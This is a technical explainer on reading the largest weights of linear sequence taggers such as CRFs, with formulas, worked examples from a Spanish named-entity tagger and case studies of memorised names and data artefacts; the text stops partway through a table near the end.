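# Reading the largest weights of a linear sequence tagger: what they show and where they mislead

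## What is a linear sequence tagger, and what does one weight do?

A linear sequence tagger is a statistical model that gives a label to every word of a text. Training assigns a number, called a weight, to each pairing of a text property with a label, and the tagger picks the labels whose weights add up to the highest total. The best-known linear sequence tagger is the conditional random field, or CRF, which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in 2001 in *Conditional Random Fields*. Researchers have used CRFs to find names in news reports, mark parts of speech and pick protein names out of biology abstracts.

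Each weight belongs to a human-readable property, such as "is capitalised", so people often explain a tagger by printing its largest positive and negative weights. How much this list explains depends on what a single weight does, which is fairly simple arithmetic.

### Labels, attributes and features

The usual example is named entity recognition, the task of finding the proper names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, location and organisation. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, point to two difficulties. Many names are too rare to appear even in a large training set, so a tagger has to recognise them from their surroundings. The labels of neighbouring words also depend on each other. For example, New York is a location, but New York Times is an organisation.

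A tagger labels a text token by token, where a token is one word or one punctuation mark. Since a name can run over several tokens, the labels have to record where each name starts and stops. In the common scheme, B-X begins an entity of type X, I-X continues it, and O marks a token outside any entity. Two public competitions, the CoNLL shared tasks of 2002 and 2003, helped to make these BIO labels standard, and recent datasets still use them, among them the one that Abdalla, Nabi and colleagues (2025) built for *Named Entity Recognition for the Kurdish Sorani Language*. A short English sentence looks like this:

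| Ana | Ruiz | reads | the | New | York | Times | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | O | B-ORG | I-ORG | I-ORG | O |

Without the token *Times*, the correct labels for *New York* would be B-LOC and I-LOC.

The tagger takes attributes as input. An attribute is a property of the text at a token, before it is paired with a label. At *York*, the attributes might include "word is york", "is capitalised", "ends in rk", "previous word is new" and "next word is times". Each has the value 1 where it holds and 0 where it does not. People choose the kinds of attribute by hand to suit the language. Marathi has no capital letters, so *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (Ingle, Ghode and colleagues, 2026) used word forms, suffixes of up to four characters, prefixes of up to three, and a flag for tokens that contain digits. For a Spanish tagger, "previous word is calle" ("street") is an obvious choice.

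A state feature pairs an attribute with a label, and each state feature has its own weight. The attribute "is capitalised" therefore has a separate weight for each label, such as B-PER, I-PER and O. A transition feature is a pair of successive labels, such as B-ORG followed by I-ORG, and it also has a weight.

Transition features connect the labels to one another. Sokolovska, Lavergne and colleagues (2009) observe in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Conditional Random Fields for Supervised Sequence Labelling* that a CRF with only state features is equivalent to a logistic regression that labels each position separately. Some CRFs also use features that test two successive labels and an attribute together, which can require many more weights. One task in the paper was to turn English spelling into sounds, with 26 letters and 53 phonemes. Pairs of a letter and a phoneme need 1,378 weights, and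 adding the previous phoneme raises the number to 73,034.

Real taggers are large. Sutton and McCallum describe a CRF for named entities, trained on Reuters news text, with 119,265 attributes, nine labels and 187,540 weights. Pairing every attribute with every label would have taken more than a million weights, so most possible pairs had none. Programs often save memory by leaving out unsupported features, the attribute-label or label-label pairs that never occur in the training data. Sutton and McCallum find that keeping them usually improves accuracy, because giving them negative weights makes wrong labellings less probable. A strongly negative weight may therefore reflect only that a pair never occurs in the training data.

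### The formula

A linear-chain CRF turns the weights into a probability for a whole label sequence. Write x for the tokens, y for one candidate sequence of labels, wₖ for the weight of feature k, and Fₖ(x, y) for the number of times feature k occurs when y labels x. Then

p(y | x) = exp( Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(x, y) ) / Z(x)

The sum inside the brackets is the score of the sequence. To compute it, go through the sentence and add a feature's weight each time the feature occurs. The exponential turns the score, which may be negative, into a positive number. Z(x) is the total of these exponentials over every possible label sequence y′ for the same tokens:

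Z(x) = Σ over all y′ of exp( Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(x, y′) )

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all the label sequences add up to 1. "Linear-chain" means each feature can involve at most two neighbouring labels, though it can use any part of the text.

Since Z(x) runs over whole sequences, no single weight corresponds to a probability. A weight does have an exact effect on comparisons. Divide the probability of one sequence by that of another, and Z(x) cancels:

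p(y | x) / p(y′ | x) = exp( Σₖ wₖ [Fₖ(x, y) − Fₖ(x, y′)] )

Each time a feature occurs in a label sequence, it adds its weight to the sequence's score. If sequence y contains the feature once and sequence y′ lacks it, the weight multiplies the odds of y against y′ by exp(weight), with all else fixed. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles those odds, and −0.7 roughly halves them. If both sequences contain the feature equally often, its weight does not affect the odds between them.

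### One case, computed

Take the fragment *in Lima* and a toy tagger with only two labels, O and B-LOC. It has five weights that are not zero:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| "word is in" with O | 2.0 |
| "is capitalised" with B-LOC | 1.5 |
| "previous word is in" with B-LOC | 0.7 |
| O followed by O | 0.5 |
| O followed by B-LOC | 0.2 |

Two tokens and two labels allow four sequences. The last column gives their probabilities after a change of the 0.7 to zero.

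| Labels for *in* and *Lima* | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability without the 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, O | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.118 | 0.210 |
| O, B-LOC | 4.4 | 81.5 | 0.786 | 0.696 |
| B-LOC, O | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| B-LOC, B-LOC | 2.2 | 9.0 | 0.087 | 0.077 |

Z(x) is the sum of the third column, about 103.7. The odds of the correct sequence, O then B-LOC, against O then O are 6.7 to 1. Without the weight of 0.7 they would be 3.3 to 1, because the weight multiplies them by exp(0.7) ≈ 2.01. The weight raises the probability of the correct sequence much less, from 0.70 to 0.79. The odds of the correct sequence against B-LOC then B-LOC are 9 to 1 with or without the weight, because "previous word is in" with B-LOC occurs in both sequences.

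The condition "with all else fixed" matters even in this small example. Changing the label of *Lima* from O to B-LOC adds three weights to the score (1.5, 0.7 and 0.2) and removes one (0.5), a net change of 1.9. The odds of 6.7 to 1 come from this net change, not from the 0.7 alone.

### Training and decoding

Training starts from sentences that people have labelled and searches for the weights that make those labels most probable. Sutton and McCallum show that the slope of the log probability with respect to one weight is the number of times its feature occurs in the human labelling minus the expected number under the model's current weights. Training therefore raises the weight while the observed count is above the expected count and lowers it while the observed count is below.

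If the objective has no further term, training stops when the two counts agree for every feature. For example, if annotators labelled 700 capitalised tokens B-LOC, the trained model's probabilities for B-LOC, summed over all capitalised tokens in the training text, also come to 700. The feature's weight takes whatever value produces this match together with all the other weights, and more than one set of weights may do so.

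With hundreds of thousands of weights, an exact match would reproduce accidents of the training text, so training usually includes a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. L2 regularisation penalises the squares of the weights and L1 regularisation their absolute sizes. The difference shows in any list of weights. In Sutton and McCallum's version of L2, the penalty on a weight is its square divided by 2σ², and setting the slope to zero gives

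wₖ = σ² × (observed count − expected count)

Under L2, a weight is proportional to the gap that training leaves between the two counts, and few weights are exactly zero. Under L1, a weight stays at zero unless the gap would otherwise exceed the strength of the penalty, so most weights are zero. In the most favourable cases that Sutton and McCallum cite, 1% of the features had nonzero weights and accuracy was comparable to that of the full model.

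Many taggers are trained with both the L1 and L2 penalties, including those of Sokolovska and colleagues. In CRFsuite, a common program for training CRFs, the parameter c1 sets the strength of L1 and c2 sets the strength of L2. Abdalla and colleagues set both to 0.1 for their Kurdish tagger.

Training and labelling both involve an enormous number of candidate label sequences, about 10¹⁹ for nine labels and a 20-token sentence. Summing over them is feasible because the labels form a chain, in which each label interacts only with its neighbours. The forward-backward algorithm passes along the sentence once in each direction and stores partial sums, so the work grows with the length of the sentence times the square of the number of labels. It computes Z(x) and the marginals. A marginal is the probability the tagger gives to one label at one token, summed over all sequences with that label at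 that token. In the toy case, the marginal of B-LOC at *Lima* is 0.786 + 0.087 = 0.873.

The tagger usually chooses its output labels with the Viterbi algorithm, which passes along the sentence much as forward-backward does but keeps the best partial score at each step instead of a sum. It returns the single most probable label sequence. Because Z(x) is the same for every candidate, this is the sequence with the highest sum of weights.

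### Weights in other linear taggers

Other taggers also score a sequence by adding weights, and their weights can look just like a CRF's when printed but mean something different. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), each weight is the logarithm of a probability, either of a word given its label or of a label given the previous label. Such a weight is never positive, and it can be interpreted on its own. *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026) studies grammatical annotation for Irabu, a Ryukyuan language of southern Japan. In its training data, the label for a genitive marker is followed by the label for a lexical word 118 times out of 124, and the label for a nominative marker is followed by one 43 times out of 67. An HMM estimated directly from these counts would give the two transitions weights of about −0.05 and −0.44. The study's CRF, which is the top layer of a neural network,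 learned +0.23 and −0.10. The genitive's weight is higher by a similar margin in both models, but a reader could not recover the probabilities, 95% and 64%, from the CRF's weights.

A maximum-entropy Markov model (MEMM) has weights of the same form as a CRF's but normalises separately at each token, over the labels that can follow the previous one. In an MEMM, exp(weight) multiplies the odds between two labels at one token, given the previous label. If a label has only one possible successor, that successor gets probability 1 whatever the text contains, so the weights have no effect there. The abstract of *Conditional Random Fields* describes this bias towards states with few successors as a limitation that CRFs avoid. A structured perceptron does not use probabilities. In training, it labels a sentence with its current weights. If it makes a mistake, it adds 1 to a feature's weight for each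 time the feature occurs in the correct sequence and subtracts 1 for each time it occurs in the wrong one. The resulting weights can be used to rank sequences, but exp(weight) is not an odds ratio.

### Linear taggers in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks now lead on accuracy wherever labelled text and pretrained models are available. On the English news text of CoNLL-2003, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists specialised neural taggers with F1 scores from 91.7 to 93.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the tagger's names that are correct with the share of the true names that it finds. For Marathi parts of speech, Ingle and colleagues include a linear CRF among their older baselines. Their strongest system is a fine-tuned neural language model, and the best accuracy they report is 88.67%. In biomedicine, according to *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition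 using GLiNER-BioMed with Targeted Dictionary-Based Post-processing* (2025), CRFs with hand-made features were among the most consistent methods before deep learning, and newer systems place a CRF on top of a pretrained language model. The transition weights in these hybrids can still be read, but they have no state features with readable names.

Limited hardware used to be a good reason to prefer a linear tagger, but it is a weaker one now. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) concludes that neural encoders are the deployable choice on small devices, and one of the encoders it tested has 166 million parameters.

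Scarce data is the better reason to use a linear tagger. On 64,563 tokens of Kurdish Sorani, Abdalla and colleagues measured an F1 of 82.5 for a CRF, 70.6 for a recurrent neural network, and 74.7 for the same type of network with a CRF layer. They did not test a pretrained transformer, so they compared the CRF only with networks that had to learn the language from this small corpus.

*Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear CRF with neural models on names in the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata*. The CRF scored 53.1, fine-tuned neural models scored between 62 and 64, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 71.1. Two smaller language models, also prompted with examples, scored below the CRF, at 20.5 and 45.3. The CRF found 71.9% of the mentions whose exact form had occurred in training, but only 8.8% of the rest. The fine-tuned neural models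 also did poorly on unseen mentions, though less so, finding between 22% and 27% of them.

Linear taggers can also be used with large language models. In *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026) set out to translate from Beja, Chintang, Chukchi, Coptic and Xibe, languages with little labelled text and poor coverage in pretrained models. They trained MarMoT, a CRF tagger from 2013, on each language and got between 82% and 96% of the parts of speech right. They then added the predicted tags and parse trees to prompts for GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, along with dictionary entries. For every language and model, at least one form of this grammatical information gave significantly better translations than the dictionary entries alone.

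## How are the largest weights read, and what have they revealed?

A full reading of a tagger's weights has five steps:

1. Train the tagger.
2. For each label, sort the state features by weight and print both ends of the list.
3. Print the transition weights as a table, with the previous label in the rows and the next label in the columns.
4. For each surprising entry, find the training sentences that contain the feature.
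5. Guess why the weight is large and test the guess, for example by correcting the data or adding an attribute and training again.

Many published readings stop after step 3. This leaves some entries unexplained, because a weight and a feature name do not show how many training examples the weight is based on or what those examples have in common.

### Tools and feature names

Most printouts of the largest weights come from two free Python packages. The first, sklearn-crfsuite, runs CRFsuite from Python and stores a trained tagger's weights in two tables, one for state features and one for transitions. sklearn-crfsuite's *Tutorial* sorts these tables and prints the 30 highest and 30 lowest state weights of a Spanish tagger, with all labels mixed in one list.

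The other package, ELI5, prints a separate list for each label next to the transition table. ELI5's *Named Entity Recognition using sklearn-crfsuite* demonstrates its filters on a similar Spanish tagger. The option `targets` limits the output to chosen labels, and `feature_re` limits it to features whose names match a pattern. With a pattern for names that begin with "word.is", only the attributes for the shape of the token remain. These are some of the weights:

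| Label | Token is in title case | Token is all capitals |
|---|---|---|
| O | −7.03 | −3.69 |
| B-LOC | +2.40 | +0.10 |
| B-PER | +1.76 | +0.05 |
| B-ORG | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| B-MISC | +0.60 | +2.02 |

Title case, a capital letter followed by small ones as in *Madrid*, has its largest positive weights with places and people. All capitals go mainly with organisations, presumably because so many use acronyms. ELI5 recommends this filter for checking that the code behind an attribute works. If a bug made the title-case attribute false at every token, its weights would all be zero, and the gap would be obvious in a table this small.

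Feature names are easy to misread. In the code of both packages, the prefix "-1:" marks a property of the previous token and "+1:" a property of the next one, while "word[-3:]" means the last three characters of the token itself. KDnuggets' *Named Entity Recognition and Classification with Scikit-Learn* trains an English tagger with the same attributes and finds a weight of +5.18 for "word[-3:]:day" with B-tim, the label that begins a time expression. The article explains that a nearby word was "day", but the feature tests whether the token itself ends in those letters, so the weight probably reflects the days of the week. Both explanations sound reasonable, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

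### A Spanish tagger, weight by weight

The tagger in sklearn-crfsuite's tutorial is a good worked example because its code, data and weights are all public. It is trained on Spanish news text from the CoNLL-2002 shared task, in which each name is labelled as a person (PER), location (LOC), organisation (ORG) or miscellaneous (MISC).

The attributes of a token are the word in lower case, its last two and last three characters, its part-of-speech tag, the first two characters of that tag, and whether the token is in title case, all capitals or all digits. The tagger also uses the word, tag and capitalisation of the tokens on either side. Two more attributes mark the first and last token of a sentence, and every token has a constant attribute called the bias.

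With c1 and c2 both at 0.1, the tagger reached an F1 of 0.770 on the test set. The tutorial then tried 50 random pairs of values. For each pair, it trained the tagger three times, each time on two thirds of the training sentences, and scored it on the remaining third. The average scores ranged from 0.701 to 0.749. The best pair, a c1 of about 0.30 and a c2 of about 0.06, raised test F1 to 0.791. The tutorial computes F1 over single tokens and leaves out the O label, so its scores are not comparable with the usual CoNLL results, which count whole names.

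These are some of the largest weights of the final tagger, sorted by the kind of cue they seem to represent:

| Kind of cue | Label | Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word shape | O | title case | −8.22 |
| Word shape | O | all capitals | −5.63 |
| Word shape | B-ORG | all capitals | +4.42 |
| Position | O | first token of the sentence | +5.64 |
| Context | I-LOC | previous word is *calle* ("street") | +4.64 |
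| Context | B-PER | previous word is *según* ("according to") | +4.58 |
| Context | B-PER | previous word is *del* ("of the") | −3.56 |
| Memorised name | B-ORG | word is *efe-cantabria* | +11.01 |
| Memorised name | B-ORG | word is *psoe-progresistas* | +9.39 |
| Memorised name | B-LOC | word is *líbano* ("Lebanon") | +4.45 |
| Apparent debris | B-MISC | word is *cc2305001730* | +4.54 |

**Word shape.** The most negative state weight, −8.22, is for O with title case. Spanish capitalizes names but not most other words, so a negative weight is expected. The first word of a sentence is also capitalized, whether or not it is a name. That probably explains the weight of +5.64 for O at the start of a sentence, which cancels about two thirds of the −8.22. Someone who saw only the title-case weight would expect the tagger to mistake ordinary opening words for names far more often than it does.

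Twenty of the 30 most negative weights are for O, the label for tokens outside any name. A negative weight for O favours every type of name, so these weights show that a token looks like a name but not which type.

The tutorial uses the weight for *calle* ("street") as an example, explaining that the next token is likely to be part of a location. The label is I-LOC, which can only continue a location that has already begun, so the annotators must have counted *calle* as part of the name, at least in the sentences behind this weight. *Según* often introduces the source of a statement, which in a news report is often a person. The negative weight for B-PER after *del* fits Spanish grammar, since personal names do not normally follow an article.

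Cues like these can work for names that never occurred in training, but the list does not show how specific they are to one label. News reports also quote organisations after *según*, and the 30 weights that the tutorial prints do not include the one for that attribute and B-ORG.

Fifteen of the 30 highest weights belong to attributes that match one exact token, and ten more belong to attributes that match one exact neighbouring word. Only three apply to large classes of tokens: the start of a sentence, a group of punctuation tags and all capitals. The tutorial gives three possible explanations for why the tagger memorised the name *psoe-progresistas*: the tagger may be overfitted, the attributes may be inadequate, or "maybe remembering is indeed helpful".

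The code gives some support to the second explanation. EFE is a Spanish news agency and PSOE is the Spanish Socialist party, so the original tokens were probably *EFE-Cantabria* and *PSOE-Progresistas*. Python's title-case test fails on such a token because *EFE* has capitals after its first letter, and the all-capitals test fails because *Cantabria* has lowercase letters. So neither shape attribute marks the token as a name, and the weight for the exact word may compensate for this. A third token of this form, *coag-extremadura*, is also in the top ten, at +5.03. A developer could test this guess by adding an attribute for "begins with a capital letter", retraining and checking whether the three weights fall.

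A weight for an exact name has an effect only when that name appears again, so its practical importance depends on how often the name recurs.

The token *cc2305001730* looks like a reference code or an account number, and it seems unlikely to help with new text. The list of negative weights also includes the label O with the ending "730", at −2.12. The token has that ending, so it may account for two of the 60 printed entries.

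Other entries are hard to interpret. I-ORG has a weight of +6.72 after the word *l*, and B-ORG has +5.29 for tokens that end in "-e". The *l* could be the Catalan article *l'*, split off from the name that follows it. Finding out would require looking up the training sentences, which the tutorial does not do.

The transition table is easier to understand. Its highest weight is +7.03, for B-ORG followed by I-ORG, and its lowest is −6.68, for O followed by I-LOC. All four transitions from O to an I label have weights below −5, which reflects the rule that a name has to begin before it can continue. The tutorial had switched on an option that gives weights to transitions that don't occur in the training data, which otherwise stay at zero. A location directly after a one-word location has a slightly positive weight, +0.36, while a person directly after a one-word person has −3.06. The difference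 could come from the way news reports list places or from a habit of the annotators, and finding out would again require reading the sentences.

ELI5's tagger shows how much such a list depends on the settings. It learned from the same sentences with almost the same attributes, but its highest weight for B-ORG is +2.70, for the plain word *efe*, and *efe-cantabria* is not among the printed weights. ELI5 stopped training after 20 rounds instead of 100, set both c1 and c2 to 0.1, and left out the two-letter endings and the weights for unsupported transitions. Because all of these differ at once, it is impossible to say which changed the list. ELI5 also trained a version with a c1 of 200, which removed most of the memorised words.

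### Regularities in verse, reading and news

Some researchers read weights to learn about the language rather than the tagger. Estes and Hench (2016), in *Supervised Machine Learning for Hybrid Meter*, trained a CRF to scan Middle High German epic verse, whose metre depends on both the stress and the length of syllables. The tagger, which gives each syllable one of eight metrical values, scored an F1 of 0.904 on 75 held-out lines. Estes and Hench chose a CRF over a neural network because they wanted to know which features mattered.

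Of the five strongest features, two concern the syllable just before the end of the line. It tends to be a "double" syllable, one long enough to fill a whole foot, and tends not to be an ordinary stressed one. Another feature favours an unstressed value when more than seven syllables remain in the line, which picks out the extra syllables that can precede the first foot. Guides for students recommend marking the stresses first. Based on these weights, Estes and Hench suggest that students begin instead with the end of the line and the extra opening syllables, so that they do not put stresses where the metre has none.

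The two researchers also conclude that the weights confirm existing metrical theory, but this is less convincing because they labelled the verses themselves, following that theory. For example, one of the top five features is a negative weight for calling a short open syllable "double". Their own definition already rules that out, so a tagger trained on their labels could hardly have learned anything else. The teaching advice is more interesting because it concerns which cues are most useful, which the definitions do not determine.

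Hara, Mochihashi and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Word Fixations in Text with a CRF Model*, used eye-tracking records of ten people reading newspaper editorials. Their CRF predicts whether a reader's eyes will stop at a word or skip it. The largest weight for stopping (5.78) is on a measure of how unusual the word's length is, which is high for long words. The largest weight for skipping (2.00) is on the reciprocal of the length, which is high for short words. Function words such as *than*, *from* and *which* also have weights that favor skipping. These weights fit the idea that readers skip short grammatical words.

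The next heaviest weights for stopping reflect the screen layout rather than the language. They belong to the last word of a line (1.33), the first word of a line (1.32) and the last word on the screen (1.26). The experiment showed the text in lines of 80 characters, five to a screen, so a different layout would have moved these effects to other words. Hara and colleagues wanted to find reading strategies that language software could use, so they needed to separate the effects of the layout from those of the words. The layout also mattered because removing all the screen-position attributes lowered the model's agreement with the readers from 0.946 to 0.894, where 1 is a perfect match.

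Features that combine several tests can be easier to interpret than single words. McCallum (2003), in *Efficiently Inducing Features of Conditional Random Fields*, describes a program that builds such combinations and keeps those that most improve the fit to the training data. In English news text, one combination joined "the article has the heading CRICKET" with "the word is an English county". In a cricket report, a county's name usually refers to its team, so the right label is usually organisation, not location. McCallum found this feature in a list ordered by when the program added each one, and it might well not have appeared in a list of the largest weights.

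### Artefacts and memorised words

An unexpected feature among the largest weights can expose a fault in the data. *Explainable Moral Values* (2024) gives an example from a logistic regression, whose weights people read in the same way. The classifier links texts to moral values, and the word "john" was important for many of these values. The name has no connection with any of them and came from the method used to generate the texts. The remedy was to leave out words that should play no part in the task, such as proper nouns.

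Weights can also reveal annotators' conventions. In KDnuggets' English tagger, the word "president" has a weight of +3.37 for the label that begins a person's name, probably because the annotators counted titles as part of names. That is a legitimate choice, but anyone combining this dataset with another would want to know about it.

The clearest case of memorisation comes from *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019), a thesis that trained a CRF to mark opinions, their sources and their targets in tweets. The tagger's F1 was only 0.287 on the test tweets, but about three times as high on the training tweets. One of the ten largest state weights, +13.44, is for tagging the word *thomasoppermann* as the target of an opinion. Thomas Oppermann was a German politician who was often the target of opinions in the training tweets. Other features in the top ten are similarly specific, such as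 "the word depends grammatically on *Urlauberin*" ("female holidaymaker"), at +14.74.

These weights made the author suspect that the tagger had learned particular words instead of general patterns, and a count of the features supports this. Of the 49,626 different features in the test tweets, 34,186 had never occurred in training, so the tagger had no useful weights for them. Memorised words also caused errors. One of the most frequent was marking *Nordkorea* ("North Korea") as the target of an opinion, whatever the rest of the tweet was about.

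### Features without readable names

All these readings depend on features that a person can understand. *Synapse at CAp 2017 NER challenge* (Sileo, Pradel and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that won a competition to find 13 types of name in French tweets, with an F1 of 0.589. The paper states the usual assumption that the features with the highest weights are the most relevant for predicting a label, and those with the lowest weights are the most relevant for preventing it.

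Part of their list is as readable as the Spanish one. The highest weight, +3.26, is for the tag O at the end of a sentence in a tweet. O also has a weight of +2.01 after "rt", which marks a retweet. The hashtag of the Paris transport company RATP has a weight of +1.68 for B-org.

Their tagger also uses fastText embeddings, which they computed from 40 million tweets. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's typical contexts, and each number is a separate attribute with a name like "ft_wo_91". Three of the ten highest weights and five of the ten lowest belong to these attributes. No one can tell from the name "ft_wo_91" why that attribute has a weight of +1.92 for the start of a transport line's name. Still, removing all the embedding attributes lowered the share of tweets that the system labelled entirely correctly from about 61% to 57.8%.

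Sileo and colleagues grouped words with similar embeddings into 100 clusters and used membership of each cluster as an additional attribute. These attributes are easier to interpret than the other embedding attributes because a reader can look up the words in a cluster, and many clusters have an obvious theme, such as football players, times of day or transport lines. They interpret the other embedding attributes only in general terms. They observe that those describing a whole tweet often have strongly negative weights, and suggest that these attributes help to rule out labels that do not suit the tweet.

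### The case for reading weights

Reading the largest weights has the advantage of being exact, because the printed numbers are the ones the tagger adds up. The thesis on German tweets used these numbers to trace an error. One tweet consisted of the words *Überall NPD Plakate* ("NPD posters everywhere", the NPD being a far-right party) and an unhappy emoticon. The annotators had marked the words as the target of an opinion and the emoticon as its expression, but the tagger found no opinion.

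The weights show where the tagger went wrong. The state features favoured the correct label at the emoticon and, with a score of just 0.13, at *Plakate*. But at the first word, *überall*, they gave "no opinion" a score of 6.515, which decided the labels of the whole tweet because the transition weights strongly favoured staying with that label. Staying with "no opinion" scored +2.69, while moving from it to a target scored −7.01 and moving to an expression of opinion scored −5.39. The thesis reports that overlooked opinions of this kind were by far the tagger's most common error.

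Reading weights also takes almost no extra work. The first version of the Spanish tagger took 32 seconds to train, and printing its weights needed no further training and no test sentences. This makes it easy to check them after every change to the data or the attributes.

Finally, the full set of weights determines how the tagger labels any sentence, while an explanation of a single prediction covers only one. Reading the weights can therefore reveal a memorised politician's name or a stray code number before it causes a visible error. But people usually read only a small part of the set. For the label O, ELI5 prints 30 weights from its first Spanish tagger and omits the other 20,215.

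## Does the sign or size of one weight mean anything by itself?

The sign or size of one weight usually means nothing by itself. A CRF's probabilities depend only on differences between the scores of label sequences, and many sets of weights produce the same differences. A weight can even change sign without affecting any probability if certain other weights change with it. The useful number is therefore usually a contrast, the difference between an attribute's weights for two labels.

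### Adding a constant to one attribute's weights

Take an attribute that has a weight for every label, and add the same number c to all of those weights. Suppose the attribute holds at n tokens of a sentence. In any candidate sequence, each of these tokens has exactly one label, and whichever label it is, the token now adds c more to the score. Every candidate's score therefore rises by nc, which multiplies its exponential by exp(nc). Z(x) grows by the same factor, so the factor cancels:

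exp(score + nc) / [exp(nc) × Z(x)] = exp(score) / Z(x)

No probability changes. In ELI5's Spanish tagger, the attribute "is in title case" has a weight for all nine labels, so the constant can be anything. The three columns of numbers below define the same tagger:

| Label | As printed | With 8 added | With 3 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | −7.03 | +0.97 | −10.03 |
| B-LOC | +2.40 | +10.40 | −0.60 |
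| B-PER | +1.76 | +9.76 | −1.24 |
| B-ORG | +1.01 | +9.01 | −1.99 |
| I-PER | +0.98 | +8.98 | −2.02 |
| B-MISC | +0.60 | +8.60 | −2.40 |
| I-ORG | +0.55 | +8.55 | −2.45 |
| I-LOC | +0.46 | +8.46 | −2.54 |
| I-MISC | −0.11 | +7.89 | −3.11 |

Title case seems to count in favour of every label, even O, in the second version and against every label, even B-LOC, in the third. The gap between B-LOC and O is 9.43 in all three. The choice of version also affects which features appear in a list of top weights. With 8 added, eight of these nine weights would be larger than any other state weight that ELI5 prints for this tagger.

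### Moving weight between the transitions and the bias

Transition weights have a similar freedom in both Spanish taggers, thanks to the bias and end-of-sentence attributes. Choose any number g(i) for each label i, and then:

- add g(i) to the weight of every transition out of label i
- subtract g(i) from the bias weight of label i
- add g(i) to the end-of-sentence weight of label i

The changes cancel over any sentence with the labels y₁, …, yₙ. Its n − 1 transitions start from the labels y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, so they add g(y₁) + … + g(yₙ₋₁). The bias applies at all n tokens and subtracts g(y₁) + … + g(yₙ). This leaves −g(yₙ), which the end-of-sentence weight cancels. Here even the score of each label sequence stays the same, so Z(x) does too.

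ELI5 trained one version of its tagger with weights for all 81 transitions. The transition from O to I-ORG, which the BIO rules forbid, got a weight of −6.19. If we set g(O) to 7 and leave the other labels unchanged, that weight becomes +0.81, and the weights of all nine transitions out of O become positive. O's bias weight falls from +3.54 to −3.46 and its end-of-sentence weight rises by 7, but the tagger still labels every text exactly as before.

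The same argument works for transitions into a label, with the start-of-sentence attribute in place of the end-of-sentence one. So even the difference between the weights of two transitions out of the same label is not fixed. Neither shift changes how much the previous label affects the choice between two next labels. In the same ELI5 tagger, the transition weight to I-ORG is 6.52 higher than the weight to B-ORG when the previous label is B-ORG, and 7.55 lower when it is O. The difference between these two gaps, 14.07, is the same in every equivalent version of the weights. With the rest of the sequence fixed, changing the previous label from O to B-ORG multiplies the odds of I-ORG against B-ORG by about 1.3 million.

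This redundancy can be useful. Sutton and McCallum note that a CRF does not need separate state features if it has features that combine a transition with the text. They still recommend including both kinds, with regularisation, when there is little data for the number of features. Regularisation spreads the weight across both kinds.

Both kinds of shift leave the tagger unchanged only if every affected pair has a weight that can move. If the program omits a pair, that pair's weight stays at zero while the others move, so the shift changes the tagger.

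### Which version does training return?

Without regularisation, all the versions fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces depends on the starting weights and the search method. A penalty on large weights determines which version results.

With L2 regularisation alone and a weight for every label, each attribute's weights sum to zero over the labels. Adding a constant c to all of them leaves the fit unchanged but changes the penalty, which is proportional to Σ(w + c)² and is smallest when c is minus the average weight. If the average were not zero, a shift would lower the penalty without changing the fit, so training would not have finished. The formula for L2 weights gives the same result, because the observed and expected counts, summed over all labels, both equal the number of tokens with the attribute.

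An L1 penalty alone is smallest when the median weight is zero, so the middle of nine weights would be zero. With both L1 and L2 penalties, the value that would be zero lies between the mean and the median. ELI5 used both penalties and stopped training after 20 rounds, so neither the mean nor the median has to be exactly zero. The title-case weights in the table add up to +0.61 as printed. In ELI5's version with a c1 of 200, where the L1 penalty dominates, the middle title-case weight is +0.03.

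In a fully trained L2 tagger, the sign of a weight therefore shows only whether the weight is above (positive) or below (negative) the attribute's average weight over all labels. A rare label such as I-MISC counts as much in that average as O, which covers most of the text.

With two labels, the zero-sum rule makes the two weights equal in size and opposite in sign. In a forum post, *What is the bias feature in CRF?*, a user of the chatbot software Rasa describes bias weights of 1.11 for O and −1.11 for an entity label. The user was puzzled that a word got the entity label despite the negative weight, and suspected that the CRF was choosing at random. Together, the two weights favour O by 2.22 at every token. A word gets the entity label when its other attributes and the transitions outweigh this difference.

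### Reading contrasts

If an attribute starts to hold at one token in a CRF and nothing else changes, the odds between two labels at that token are multiplied by exp(contrast), where the contrast is the attribute's weight for the first label minus its weight for the second. This is true whatever the rest of the sentence contains. The attribute multiplies the exponentiated score of every label sequence that gives the token label y by exp(weight for y). The marginal probability of y is the sum of these exponentiated scores divided by Z(x), and Z(x) cancels in the odds.

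The proper-noun tag in ELI5's first tagger shows why this matters. For the tag NP, which marks proper nouns, the label I-PER has a weight of −0.301. This looks odd, since it seems to mean that being a proper noun counts against being part of a person's name. The comparison with other labels looks different:

| I-PER compared with | Other label's weight | Contrast | Effect on the odds of I-PER |
|---|---|---|---|
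| O | −2.106 | +1.805 | × 6.1 |
| I-ORG | −0.304 | +0.003 | × 1.0 |
| B-PER | +0.589 | −0.890 | × 0.41 |

The tag strongly favours I-PER over O. It does not help separate people from organisations inside a name, and it favours the start of a person's name over the continuation. The negative sign is a fair guide only to the last of these comparisons. The effects are larger than the table shows, because ELI5's code stores this tag as two identical attributes, which together multiply the odds of I-PER against O by 37.

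Contrasts also help in interpreting title case. Its weight for B-LOC is 9.43 higher than its weight for O, but only 0.64 higher than its weight for B-PER, which is a factor of about 1.9 when exponentiated. Title case is therefore strong evidence for a name, but weak evidence that the name is a place rather than a person.

### From contrasts to probabilities

One contrast gives the change in the odds between two labels, but it does not show whether either label becomes more probable. In ELI5's tagger with all transitions, the attribute "is all capitals" has weights of −3.69 for O, +0.10 for B-LOC and +3.04 for B-ORG. Imagine two tokens at which only these three labels have any real chance. The table gives their marginals before and after the attribute is switched on:

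| | O | B-LOC | B-ORG |
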